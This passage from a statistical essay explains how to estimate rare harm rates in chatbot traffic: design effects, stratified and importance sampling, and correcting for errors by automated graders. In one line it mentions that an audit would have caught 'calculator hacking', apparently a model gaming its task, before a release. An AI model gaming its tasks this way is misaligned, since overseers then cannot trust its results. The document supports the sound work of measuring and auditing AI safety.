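Since *np* is the expected number of cases, the relative error is about one over the square root of the number of cases. It is 10% with 100 cases, 20% with 25 and 50% with four. A relative error of 20% requires *n* = 25/*p* turns, which is about 23,000 for sexual content, 64,000 for hate and 676,000 for self-harm. Reducing the error for self-harm to 10% would take four times as many turns, or 2.7 million.

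OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 turns is barely large enough to estimate the self-harm rate with 20% precision. It contains about 26 cases, so the exact interval around the published rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns is 2.4 to 5.4.

Statistical agencies base publication rules on this relationship. Until its 2022 data, NCHS withheld death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths, where the relative error is about 23% or more. Kochanek and colleagues describe that limit as convenient but "somewhat arbitrary". The newer standards, which *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (2023) tests, require at least 10 events and a 95% interval no wider than 160% of the estimate. Sexual content is the only category in the invented sample that would meet either rule. Harassment, with nine cases, is one short of the newer rule's minimum.

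### When one user supplies several cases

These formulas all assume that the sampled turns are independent. This is nearly true if the auditor draws turns uniformly from a huge service, because two sampled turns will rarely come from the same person. It is not true if the auditor samples users and labels many turns from each, because someone who gets one violating reply is more likely than others to get another.

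The design effect measures the damage. It is the variance of the estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. When every user contributes *m* turns, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between labels from the same user. Suppose the 20,000 turns come from 2,000 users with ten turns each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the sample is worth only about 10,500 independent turns. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. Parker, Talih and colleagues (2023), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, use it instead of the raw number when they judge whether a survey estimate is reliable.

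The auditor can also estimate the design effect from the cases. Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for a standard error that allows for clusters, by adding up the products of deviations within each cluster. For rare events it simplifies to

design effect ≈ Σ *c*ᵤ² / Σ *c*ᵤ,

where *c*ᵤ is the number of cases from user *u*. If the eight cases of emotional reliance come from eight users, this is 8/8 = 1 and nothing changes. If five come from one user and three from three others, it is (25 + 3)/8 = 3.5. The eight cases are then worth about 2.3 independent ones, and the interval widens from 17 to 79 per 100,000 to very roughly 6 to 135.

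Such an estimate is unreliable because it depends on four users. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true value less often than they should in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well. For a category with no cases, the formula gives 0/0, so the auditor has to borrow a design effect from elsewhere. With a design effect of 3.5, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of extremism at 52 per 100,000 instead of 15.

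### Many categories at once

A 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the chance that at least one interval misses grows with the number of categories. If the intervals were independent and each had exactly 95% coverage, at least one would miss in 43% of reports with eleven categories and 64% of reports with twenty. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the categories. For eleven categories, this raises the exact upper limit for zero cases from 18 to 30 per 100,000.

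Williams and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they searched GPT-5.4's traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. Before they looked at the results, they worked out how common a new type would have to be for the audit to find it reliably. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would find any type with at least ten occurrences in the sample. They also wanted the total chance of missing any sufficiently common type to be at most 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is the lowest rate at which

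P(fewer than 10 occurrences) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005.

A count that averages 20 falls below ten 0.5% of the time, so the threshold for about 700,000 items is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

Most of that figure comes from the requirement of ten occurrences. If one occurrence were enough and there were only one new type, the rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000. Allowing for ten types would raise this to 0.76, and requiring ten occurrences of each raises it to 2.86. The limit on the number of types matters much less, since allowing a hundred types instead of ten would raise the threshold only to about 3.4. With 20,000 turns, the original rule would give a threshold of 100 per 100,000, and only sexual content, of the eleven categories, is above that.

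The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which supports the claim that none was more common than 2.86 per 100,000 only if the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it never overlooks a type with ten or more occurrences. The evidence for perfect recall is thin. In a retrospective test, the researchers found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and still needed ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise some type at all, it could not set an upper limit on that type's rate, however large the sample.

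## Choosing which conversations to label

If every turn has the same chance of selection, as the calculations so far assumed, almost all the labels go to harmless turns. Developers can often use a small, inexpensive classifier to give every logged turn a risk score. The auditor can then sample high-scoring turns more heavily and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. The correction depends only on the selection probabilities, which the auditor sets, and not on any theory of where harm occurs. Statisticians call this design-based inference.

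### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

The inclusion probability πⱼ of turn *j* is the probability that the sampling plan selects it. Let *I*ⱼ be 1 if the turn ends up in the sample and 0 if it does not, so that *I*ⱼ averages πⱼ over repeated samples. The estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 divides each sampled label by its inclusion probability:

estimated number of violations = Σ *I*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ/πⱼ.

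Over repeated samples each *I*ⱼ/πⱼ averages 1, so the sum averages Σ *Y*ⱼ, the true number of violations. Dividing by *N* gives the prevalence. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, describe the weight 1/πⱼ as the number of population units a sampled unit represents, so a turn with a 1 in 100 chance of selection represents 100 turns.

Hansen and Hurwitz had published a version for sampling with replacement in 1943. The auditor makes *m* independent draws, each of which picks turn *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, and averages *Y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ over the draws. A single draw averages Σ *p*ⱼ × *Y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ, which is again the true number of violations, *T*. The variance of the estimate is

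(1/*m*) Σ *p*ⱼ(*Y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ − *T*)².

This would be zero if the auditor could draw only violations, each with probability 1/*T*, because every draw would then give an estimate of exactly *T*. That would require already knowing which conversations are violations, but a good risk score lets the auditor approximate it.

Neither estimator works if some violations can't be selected, or if the chances of selection are unknown. Collections of difficult examples usually have both problems. Williams and colleagues used one such collection, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, to predict whether types of harmful content would become more or less common after a release. It contains real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts gave the right direction 7 times, compared with 12 for simulations based on a uniform sample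 of traffic. For extremism, no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, and the resulting forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.1 per 100,000 turns, while the measured rate was 4.6.

### A worked example with two strata

Suppose a service logs a million turns, of which 500 are violations in some category, or 50 per 100,000. A classifier scores every turn, and the top 1% (10,000 turns) contains 400 of the violations, a rate of 4%. The other 990,000 turns contain 100, or about 10 per 100,000. The auditor can label 10,000 turns.

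A simple random sample would contain five cases on average, for a relative error of about 1/√5, or 45%. In a stratified sample, the auditor draws separately from each group, or stratum. If stratum *h* has a share *W*ₕ of all turns, a rate *p*ₕ and *n*ₕ labels, the estimate is the sum of the strata's sample rates weighted by *W*ₕ, and its variance is

Σ *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ.

Neyman showed in 1934 that this is smallest when *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here that product is 0.00196 for the top 1% and 0.00995 for the rest, so about 16% of the labels should go to the top 1%.

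| Plan | Labels in the top 1% | Labels in the rest | Expected cases | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 5 | 45% |
| Strata in proportion to size | 100 | 9,900 | 5 | 44% |
| Neyman split | 1,650 | 8,350 | 67 | 24% |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 29% |
| Nine-tenths in the top 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 360 | 63% |

The Neyman split is as precise as a simple random sample of about 35,000 turns. The last plan finds 72 times as many cases as the simple random sample but is less precise, so finding more cases does not always improve precision. An auditor who ignored the weights under the Neyman split would report 67 cases in 10,000 turns, or 670 per 100,000, which is 13 times the true rate.

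The 100 violations that the classifier missed limit the precision. Under the Neyman split, each violation found in the top 1% represents about 6 violations, and each one found in the rest represents about 119. A sample contains only 0.84 violations from the rest on average, and 43% of samples contain none. The estimate is typically about 40 per 100,000 with none, about 52 with one, and about 64 with two.

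Samples with no heavy case also look the most precise. The textbook interval for such a sample would run from about 31 to 49 and miss the true rate, because the formula treats the other 990,000 turns as free of violations. By the rule of three, 8,350 turns without a case are consistent with a rate of up to 36 per 100,000 in that stratum, so a more realistic upper limit for the whole service is about 75.

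Even if the auditor knew the exact number of violations in the top 1% and used all 10,000 labels on the rest, the relative error would still be 20%. A classifier that put 95% of the violations in the top 1% would help more, lowering the relative error of the best split to 14%. If the classifier put only half of them there, the error would be 35%.

The Neyman split depends on the rates the auditor is trying to estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) calls it generally infeasible for that reason. In this example, though, a rough guess of the rates would be enough, because the relative error stays below 25% if the top 1% gets anywhere from 10% to 30% of the labels. Last month's rates or a small pilot would probably provide one.

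Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, instead give each stratum labels in proportion to its size and favour high-scoring items within it. They tested this on the errors of six classifiers. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as simple random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, and adding strata raised this to 1.65 times. On handwritten digits, sampling by score alone was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 2.20 times for the combination. The error rates in these tests ran from 0.44% to 19%, so they provide little evidence about harms that are a hundred times rarer.

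### Pinterest's daily sample

Two strata use only a little of the information in a score. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give every item its own sampling weight,

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^ν (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε),

where *C*ⱼ is the item's views that day and *s*ⱼ is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The chance that a draw picks the item is *p*ⱼ, its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk count, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. For a chatbot whose replies each have one reader, only the part in brackets matters. Items that have no score yet get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

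The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every item eligible, however low its score. The score affects only which items the grader sees, never the label. The estimate then undoes the uneven sampling:

estimated prevalence = Σ(*C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ) / Σ(*C*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ),

with both sums over the sampled items. Pinterest can therefore replace its risk model without changing what the metric measures.

A tiny minimum chance of selection prevents bias, but estimates can still be far off. Suppose a violation among a million chat turns scores so low that its chance of selection is 1 in 100,000. If the sample includes it, it counts as 100,000 violations and raises the estimated prevalence to around 10%. An auditor can limit this effect by reserving some draws for uniform sampling. If a fifth of the draws are uniform, no turn can have more than five times the weight it would have in a simple random sample.

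To monitor uneven weights, Pinterest's dashboards show a version of the effective sample size,

(Σ*a*ⱼ)² / Σ*a*ⱼ², where *a*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ.

This equals the number of labels if all the *a*ⱼ are equal, and is far smaller if a few of them are much larger than the others.

Dobi and colleagues tested the design on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5% were violations, with 10,000 labels and 500 repetitions. Sampling by views alone (γ = 0) gave a sample with 0.5% violations. Including the risk score (γ = 1) raised that to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would. Setting γ to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights dominated each estimate. They advise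 using the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

The effective sample size is easy to misread because it roughly describes the precision for a category unrelated to the risk score. As γ went from 0 to 1, it fell from 100% to 43% of the labels, even though the estimate became much more precise. In the worked example, the Neyman split has an effective sample size of about 8,500, but for the category the classifier targets, it gives the same precision as 35,000 random labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend tracking the number of violations in the sample as well.

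They also simulated an outdated risk model. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and by 63% with severe deterioration. In a year of real use, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how precise the published design is for policies with the rarest violations.

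Pinterest uses one daily sample for every breakdown. It stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each country, part of the site and so on, and applies the same formula to those views alone. A chatbot developer could do the same for Spanish, for example, by keeping only the sampled turns in Spanish, with their original weights. This needs no extra labels, but the estimates are less precise. If a tenth of the traffic and a tenth of the violations in the worked example were in Spanish, the relative error for Spanish would be about 75%, compared with 24% overall.

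### Dividing one budget among many categories

A risk score for self-harm does little to help find extremism. *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of a survey textbook, warns that the best selection probabilities for one variable may be far from the best for others, and says this generally rules out the method for surveys with many purposes. The worked example suggests that the loss of precision depends on how heavily the auditor oversamples high-scoring conversations. If the classifier targets self-harm and its scores are unrelated to extremism, the Neyman split raises the standard error for extremism by only 8% compared with a simple random sample, while the even split raises it by 40%.

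If each category has its own grading prompt, as at OpenAI, the auditor can also draw a separate sample for each category, and must then decide how many labels each one gets. Suppose the auditor has 500,000 labels to divide between sexual content (110.2 per 100,000) and self-harm (3.7 per 100,000), and uses simple random sampling for both.

| Aim | Labels for self-harm | Relative error, self-harm | Relative error, sexual content |
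| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest total variance | 77,000 | 59% | 5% |
| Equal numbers of labels | 250,000 | 33% | 6% |
| Equal relative errors | 484,000 | 24% | 24% |

Minimising the total variance makes the number of labels in each category proportional to the square root of its rate, so the common category gets most of them. Giving every category the same relative error requires labels in inverse proportion to the rate. Minimising total variance looks like the wrong aim for a safety report, because it gives the fewest labels to the rarest harms, which are often the most serious. Pinterest sets a daily labelling budget for each policy. Dobi and colleagues calculate that its typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels are enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate.

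An alternative is to keep labelling each category until its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for tests of language models. In the main experiment, the tool stopped a test once a 97% Bayesian interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. This cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% in nine settings and changed the scores by 0.006 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale.

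Those thresholds are much too loose for harm rates. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the interval has to be less than 1 percentage point wide. That is 1,000 per 100,000, about nine times the rate for sexual content, and a few hundred harmless turns would be enough to make the interval that narrow. Harm rates need a rule based on relative error. An auditor could keep labeling until the sample contains 25 cases, which gives a relative error of about 20%. Because sampling then always ends on a case, *y*/*n* is about 4% too high on average, and using (*y* − 1)/(*n* − 1) removes that bias. The rule also sets no limit on the number of turns to label, which for self-harm would average 676,000.

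In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each new trial on the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for agents, their method needed 43% to 44% fewer trials than dividing trials equally among the prompts. It had little advantage on a set of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way. Ordinary traffic is probably closer to that case, since nearly every turn is harmless, unless a risk score separates the turns first.

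### Failures too rare to sample from traffic

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their simulations could oversample conversations where failure is likely and then correct for the bias. Several research groups already do this with text they generate themselves.

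In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They generate replies with a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is importance sampling, which is inverse-probability weighting applied to replies instead of turns. It matched estimates from 10,000 replies from the original model while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 replies.

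Their results also show how much a single reply can miss. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge. It also applies to fixed prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

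*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary access to the model. It splits a rare event into steps, each fairly likely given the one before. If 10% of prompts produce a very long reply, 10% of those a longer one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme reply has a probability of 0.1%. No step requires waiting for a 1 in 1,000 event. With as few as 200 trials, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, generate excessively long text. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn against reading the results as prevalence in deployment.

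These methods work best when failures cluster where the search can find them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative error of about 1%, on variations of school mathematics problems where a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. Searching for the worst inputs can also turn up behaviour too rare to occur in practice, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out. To get a prevalence from any of these methods, a developer would have to start from real prompts with known selection probabilities and average the estimated risks, weighted to account for those probabilities.

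### More labels or more modelling

A developer who can grade a million chats has good reason not to use statistical models. At OpenAI's published rate, a million random turns would contain about 37 cases of self-harm, which gives a relative error of 16%, and sampling with a good risk score would reduce that error. Labels are also getting cheaper. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, and Dobi and colleagues estimate that each label costs about 95% less than human review. A weighted direct estimate has almost no sampling bias, while a model that pulls rates towards each other can move the estimate for a truly unusual category away from its true rate.

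But a million labels are too few if the developer wants more than one overall figure. Spread over a 13-week quarter, they cover about 77,000 turns a week, and fewer than three of them would be cases of self-harm. A language with 1% of the traffic would have 10,000 labeled turns in the whole quarter, and probably no cases. In OpenAI's own data, Williams and colleagues had only about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2, so its extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 represents one or two cases. The apparent fivefold rise with GPT-5.4 depends heavily on those cases.

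Some labels also remain slow to produce. If a clinician needs two minutes per conversation, labeling 20,000 conversations takes almost 670 hours, or about four months of full-time work. An outside auditor may be unable to label more than that, and may also lack risk scores for the developer's traffic. Collecting more labels also doesn't correct a grader's misreading of the policy. Dobi and colleagues say that when label quality is the limiting factor, a larger sample does not make the metric more convincing.

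A developer with a million labels can probably estimate one overall rate per category per quarter without pooling. Even the largest developers have too few cases for weekly rates, small languages and expert judgements, so statistical models that pool data are worth their extra assumptions there.

Any such model has to account for how the auditor chose the turns. A model fitted to the raw labels from the Neyman split would estimate a rate of 670 per 100,000 instead of 50. If the auditor had oversampled for one category only, partial pooling would pull the other categories' estimates towards that inflated rate. To correct for this, the auditor can weight each turn by 1/πⱼ when fitting the model, or include the stratum or risk score as a predictor and average the predictions over all logged turns, as MRP does with other traits of the traffic. Either way, the auditor has to store each turn's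 score and inclusion probability with its label, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the score or probability after the classifier has changed.

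## Errors made by the automated grader

Even a well-designed sample gives a wrong rate if the labels are wrong. A grader can miss violations or flag harmless turns. For rare harms, false alarms matter far more than misses because almost every turn is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

Let *p* be the true rate, *r* the grader's sensitivity (the share of true violations it flags) and *f* its false positive rate (the share of harmless turns it wrongly flags). The rate that the grader reports is then

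*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

For extremism, with a true rate of 4.6 per 100,000 turns, suppose the grader catches 90% of violations and labels 99.99% of harmless turns correctly, so that it wrongly flags about 10 turns per 100,000. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 4.6 + 10 = 14.1 per 100,000, about three times the true rate, and only 29% of the flagged turns are real violations. The table applies the same error rates to other categories.

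| Category | True rate per 100,000 | Measured rate | Measured / true | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 109.2 | 0.99 | 91% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 67.1 | 1.06 | 85% |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 74% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 55% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 13.3 | 3.6 | 25% |

The estimated rate for sexual content is nearly right only because two errors happen to almost cancel. Per 100,000 turns, the grader misses about 11 violations and wrongly flags about 10 other turns. The errors would cancel exactly at a true rate of *f*/(1 − *r* + *f*), where *r* is the grader's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. Here that is about 100 per 100,000, and at the same error rates the grader overestimates any rarer category.

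A grader that misses half of the violations halves the measured rate, but false alarms can multiply it many times over when violations are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 1,000, the measured rate for extremism would be 104 per 100,000 turns, about 23 times the true rate. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune Pinterest's grading prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

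False alarms also distort trends. If the true rate of extremism doubled to 9.2, the measured rate would rise by only 29%, to 18.3. If the developer instead halved the false positive rate by improving the grader's prompt, the measured rate would fall by a third even though the model had not changed.

In a footnote to its mental health figures, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post doesn't give the detection system's error rates or a correction for them.

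A low measured rate limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised. OpenAI's extremism grader flagged 4.6 per 100,000 turns in total, so its false alarms cannot exceed that rate, though all 4.6 could be false. The 0.8 measured for GPT-5.2 is better evidence that some were real, since false alarms at a constant rate could account for only about 0.8 of the later 4.6. This evidence is still weak, because the 0.8 represents one or two cases and the new model may write in ways that the grader wrongly flags more often.

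### Correcting with known error rates

If the error rates are known, the auditor can solve the equation for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example it gives (14.1 − 10)/0.9, or 4.6 per 100,000.

The result depends heavily on *f*. Assuming that *f* is 8 per 100,000 gives 6.8, assuming 12 gives 2.4, and assuming 15 gives a negative rate. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% gives 5.2, and assuming 100% gives 4.1.

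By the rule of three, showing that the grader's false positive rate, *f*, is below 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless turns without a single false alarm. A grader with half that rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. If an expert needed two minutes to confirm that each turn was harmless, checking the test set would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

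Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of turns the grader labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and violating turns in the expert-labelled test set. With 700,000 graded turns, 20,000 harmless test turns and 100 violating ones, the standard error for extremism is 8 per 100,000, nearly twice the rate itself. Almost all of it comes from the uncertainty about *f*. Grading more traffic would barely help, and reducing that part of the error to about 1 per 100,000 would take a million harmless test turns.

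The correction works much better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, using 1,000 test items and 200 expert labels. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be tolerable for a win rate but is too wide to be useful for a harm rate.

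A Bayesian version avoids negative rates. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, estimate prevalence together with the distributions of the classifier's scores for true and false cases, so the final interval includes the uncertainty from validation. Their validation sets had 250 to 2,500 items, and in most sets about half or more of the items were positive, so the good results are weak evidence about how the method performs on harms that occur a few times in 100,000.

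### Checking the flagged turns

False alarms occur only among flagged turns, so experts can measure them without reading hundreds of thousands of harmless turns. In the example, the grader flags about 99 of 700,000 turns. Experts can read all 99 in a little over three hours and would confirm about 29 as violations. The rate of violations that the grader caught is therefore 4.1 per 100,000 turns, and calculating it doesn't require *f*.

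The grader also missed about three violations, which are somewhere among the other 699,900 turns. A random sample of 4,000 of those turns would almost certainly contain none of them. The auditor should instead favour turns with high risk scores and weight each violation found by the inverse of its selection probability π:

estimated rate = (confirmed flags + Σ 1/π over violations found among unflagged turns)/*n*.

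Suppose all three missed violations are among the 1% of unflagged turns with the riskiest scores, about 7,000 turns, and experts read 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the rest. The standard error of the estimated rate is then about 0.9 per 100,000. It would be about 10.6 per 100,000 if the experts instead read 4,100 random turns and ignored the grader.

That precision depends on the risk score. If some kind of violation gets low scores, the experts can find it only in the 2,000 turns they check from the low-risk group, and finding none there is consistent with a rate of up to 150 per 100,000. Expert checks therefore give a good minimum for the rate but a much weaker maximum.

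The auditor can get a tighter maximum by testing the grader on known violations, such as those from user reports. If the grader catches 90 of 100, a 95% interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%, and dividing the confirmed rate of 4.1 by these limits gives 4.4 to 5.0. But people tend to report obvious violations, which are probably also easier for the grader to catch. If it catches only half of the violations in real traffic, the true rate is 8.3.

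At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues send human reviewers a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same selection probabilities. A test set assembled for convenience could give the wrong error rates, since the grader may do worse on risky or widely viewed items. The team normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and applies Rogan and Gladen's correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the grader in the table, this rule would mean correcting every category except sexual content. The team also treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have reviewed the cases that contribute most to it, because grading errors tend to push rare rates upwards.

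### Prediction-powered inference

If experts check a random subset of *m* turns, the auditor can estimate the grader's average error directly and subtract it:

estimated rate = *q* − (1/*m*) Σ(*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ),

where *Ŷ*ⱼ is the grader's label for turn *j* and *Y*ⱼ the expert's. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its modern form is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the experts are right. Two-phase checking, where experts read all the flagged turns and a weighted sample of the others, is the same estimator with unequal selection probabilities.

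Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance for PPI that for rare harms is approximately

*q*/*n* + (share of turns the grader gets wrong)/*m*.

If experts label *m* random turns and ignore the grader, their estimate has a variance of about *p*/*m*. Plain PPI therefore gives a higher variance than ignoring the grader whenever the grader makes more mistakes than there are violations. In the extremism example, there are 4.6 violations per 100,000 turns, and the grader makes 10.5 mistakes over the same number of turns.

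A tuned version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimated rate = expert rate in the subset + λ(grader's rate in all other turns − grader's rate in the subset).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best λ here is 0.28. The table gives the standard errors for 20,000 random expert labels and 700,000 graded turns, for this grader and for one with a false positive rate of only 0.1 per 100,000.

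| Estimator | Standard error, *f* = 10 per 100,000 | Standard error, *f* = 0.1 per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Rogan and Gladen | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| PPI | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| PPI++ | 4.1 | 1.8 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction if the experts check a random subset, and that optimally tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. But the gain is still small with the worse grader. The fraction by which the variance falls is roughly the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the experts'. For rare harms, this is about the grader's sensitivity times the fraction of its flags that are correct. For the worse grader, that is 0.9 × 0.29, or 26%, which is equivalent to adding about 7,000 expert labels, compared with about 117,000 for the better grader.

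The results are also more uneven than these standard errors suggest. A sample of 20,000 expert labels contains 0.9 violations on average, and about 40% of such samples contain none. In those samples, PPI++ with an estimated λ returns a rate of zero, and the auditor can't estimate the sensitivity needed for Rogan and Gladen's correction. For very rare harms, experts' time is better spent on flagged and high-risk turns than on random ones.

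Lee and colleagues give a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. For a rare harm and a sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a false positive rate below about 0.72 times the harm's true rate. For extremism, that means fewer than 3.3 false alarms per 100,000 harmless turns.

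### What has to stay constant

An auditor who has new expert labels from the same traffic doesn't have to assume that the grader's errors are stable. But developers often reuse old labels, and each correction then assumes that a different quantity has stayed constant. Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes this of the grader's error rates, PPI assumes it of the grader's average error, and conditional calibration assumes it of the violation rates among flagged and unflagged turns.

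Suppose experts checked the grader in March, when the rate of extremism was 4.6 cases per 100,000 turns, and the auditor applies their results to April's traffic. The table shows the outcome for three possible changes, in the same units.

| Change in April | True rate | Measured rate | Constant error rates | Constant average error | Constant shares of real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
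| Violations double, false alarms stay the same | 9.2 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| News events raise false alarms by half | 4.6 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| All talk of extremism doubles, harmful or not | 9.2 | 28.3 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

This explains why two papers appear to disagree. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan and Gladen's correction because, in their simulation, it stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the calibration and test data, while the alternatives did not. Their simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, as in the top row. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that such corrections fail under covariate shift (as in the bottom row), when the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is a violation does not.

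According to *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which assumption is more plausible depends on how the labels arise. If the true label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, error rates tend to be stable. If the features determine the label, the relation between scores and labels may be stable, though this requires a further assumption. Policy violations look more like the second case, since whether a reply breaks the policy depends on its text. But a flag summarises that text very crudely, and flags on news discussions may be correct much less often than flags elsewhere.

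Multicalibration deals with this by requiring scores to be right within groups. A calibrated score of 0.3 means that 30% of turns with that score are violations. A multicalibrated score also has to meet this standard within each group on a chosen list, such as Spanish turns, fiction or discussions of the news:

average of (*Y* − score) ≈ 0 among turns with the same score in the same group.

The auditor then averages the scores over all traffic. If only 5% of flags on news discussions are real, five more such flags per 100,000 turns would add 0.25 to the estimated rate. They would add 1.5 if the auditor instead used the share of all flags that are real, 29%, and 5.6 under Rogan and Gladen's correction.

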